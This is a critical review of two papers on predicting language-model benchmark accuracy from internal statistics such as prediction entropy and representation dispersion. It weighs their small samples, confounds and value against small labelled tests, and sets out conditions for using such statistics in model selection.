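Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, profiled eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: five from the Qwen family, two from LLaMA and one from Mistral. They used 100 prompts from a public set of instructions and computed three statistics:

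- the lowest entropy of the next-token prediction
- the highest effective rank of the hidden states, in its matrix version
- the highest participation ratio, which measures how evenly the variance of the hidden states spreads over different directions.

The nine correlations between these statistics and scores on three benchmarks, covering knowledge, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, ranged from about −0.75 to −0.32. Most were not significant.

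Chakraborty and colleagues take these results as evidence that benchmarks miss internal properties of models. But eight models are too few to show that a relation is weak. With eight models, a correlation of −0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.95 to −0.10. After a correction for nine tests, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.87 in absolute value to be significant (own calculation, assuming normally distributed data). The five Qwen models differ mainly in size, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated models would.

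Chakraborty and colleagues also designed two tasks to match their statistics. One is to recognise and resolve an ambiguity, and the other is to continue a sequence of symbols such as "DYDYDY". The researchers report strong correlations between these tasks and the corresponding statistics. This is not an independent test of model selection, because they designed the tasks to fit the statistics and used the same eight models. They are also inconsistent about which model did best on the sequence task, naming Mistral-7B in one place and Qwen-7B in another.

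Chakraborty and colleagues' advice to prefer models with low prediction entropy where errors are dangerous needs separate evidence, because a model that gives a wrong answer with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. They warn that a very low value may indicate overconfidence. Testing whether a model's confidence is justified requires comparing it with the share of correct answers on labelled questions. They mention attention dispersion and activation sparsity only as possible additions to their framework.

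Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, compare models using a single statistic, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between pairs of hidden vectors. This representation dispersion is 0 if all the vectors point in the same direction and 1 on average if they are unrelated. Across model families including LLaMA and Qwen, and on encyclopedia articles, news and scientific abstracts, models with higher dispersion tended to have lower perplexity. Adding a term to the training objective that pushes hidden vectors apart also lowered perplexity. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that dispersion affects perplexity, although the extra term may change more than the dispersion.

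*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* proposes using dispersion on unlabelled text to decide which models to evaluate first. Another abstract of the paper, for ICLR 2026, makes the stronger claim that dispersion can predict accuracy in new domains and so help with model selection.

Predicting perplexity from dispersion would not be useful by itself. Anyone who can run a model on unlabelled text to get its hidden states can calculate perplexity from the same run, because the text contains the correct next tokens. Comparing models with different tokenizers requires a loss per character or byte, since perplexity per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Dispersion helps in choosing a model only if it predicts task accuracy better than the loss does, or improves the prediction when combined with the loss.

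Dispersion also has confounds, such as a component shared by all the hidden vectors. Suppose each hidden vector is the sum of the same constant vector and an individual part a third as long, and the individual parts are unrelated to each other and to the constant. The average cosine is then 0.9 and the dispersion is 0.1. Subtracting the constant raises the dispersion to about 1 without changing the differences between tokens (own arithmetic). Massive activations could act like this constant if they occur at many of the measured tokens, so a comparison between model families should report dispersion before and after subtracting the average vector.

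### Comparing a statistic with a small labelled test

With six models, a correlation between an internal statistic and accuracy must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to reach p < 0.05, and a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98. The alternative is to test the models on the task, where 400 labelled questions are enough to estimate each model's accuracy with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points (own arithmetic).

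These two kinds of evidence can be put on the same scale. Let r be the true correlation between the statistic and accuracy among the models someone might choose, and let σ be the standard deviation of accuracy among those models. For models with accuracies near 50%, the statistic is worth as much as n labelled questions, where

n = r² / (1 − r²) × 0.25 / σ²

This comes from calculating how many questions would give results with the same correlation with true accuracy. The table assumes a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The last column, calculated for this report assuming normal distributions, gives the chance of ranking two randomly chosen models correctly.

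| Correlation with accuracy | Equivalent number of labelled questions | Two models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13 | 67% |
| 0.81 | 75 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 360 | 90% |

A statistic that just reaches significance with six models would be about as informative as a test of 75 labeled questions, if its true correlation were as high as the measured one. At one minute per question, a person could label 75 questions in an hour and a quarter, and 400 in under seven hours. The test would also measure accuracy on the actual task, while the statistic would only predict it from a relation found in other models.

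If the candidates are closer in accuracy, the formula gives more questions for the same correlation, because small differences are hard to measure with labels. But a correlation found among very different models is usually weaker among similar ones. A statistic that distinguishes a 0.5-billion-parameter model from a 14-billion-parameter one may be useless for choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models.

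Searching for the best statistic makes chance findings more likely. If a researcher tries 20 independent combinations of layers, formulas and ways of handling sinks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 0.81 threshold with six models even if none is related to accuracy (own arithmetic). Real combinations overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower, but the problem remains unless the researcher tests the chosen combination on new models.

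### Conditions for use

Someone who wants to choose models by attention entropy, activation sparsity or a similar statistic should check five conditions:

1. The weights of every candidate are open, or the developer can run the measurement.
2. The protocol is fixed before the results are known. It specifies the texts, their length, the token position, the layers, the formula and the treatment of sinks and massive activations. Because models differ in depth, the rule for choosing layers has to work for all of them, for example by taking the layer halfway through each model.
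3. The statistic predicts accuracy in model families that played no part in developing it. Leaving out one model at a time is too easy a test if its larger and smaller siblings remain. Leaving out a whole family at a time is better.
4. The statistic improves on simpler predictors. These include the parameter count, the loss on text from the same domain and the result of a small labelled test.
5. The ranking stays the same with other prompts and, where possible, other training seeds.

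The fifth condition also limits how well a statistic can predict anything. Suppose normalized entropy has a standard deviation of 0.05 between models and 0.03 between sets of prompts for the same model. If entropy is measured on one set of prompts, its correlation with accuracy can be at most 0.86 (own arithmetic). Using more prompts raises this limit but doesn't remove variation between training seeds.

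### Where a statistic could save work

A statistic is more useful when labels are scarce, as they may be for specialized medical questions or a language with few existing tests. If a specialist needs half an hour to write and check each question, 400 questions take 200 hours, and a statistic as informative as 75 questions would save up to 37 hours. But the correlation has to come from other domains, where labels exist, so a small test in the new domain is still necessary to check that it holds there.

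A statistic could also reduce the number of models that need a full evaluation. A team with 50 candidates could use the statistic and the loss to drop the least promising ones, then test the rest on labelled questions. Testing a few of the rejected models as well would show whether the statistic is leading the team to drop good ones.

Comparing checkpoints or layers of one model avoids many of the confounds that arise in comparisons between model families. Li, Li and colleagues report that layers with higher dispersion provide the best representations for methods that predict the next word by looking up similar passages. Choosing a layer by its dispersion avoids a search through all the layers, and a researcher can check the choice by testing it against a few others. For checkpoints, the loss is usually the first measure to use because the training software already records it. Internal statistics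 are most useful for faults that the loss doesn't yet show, such as attention scores that keep growing while the loss remains steady.
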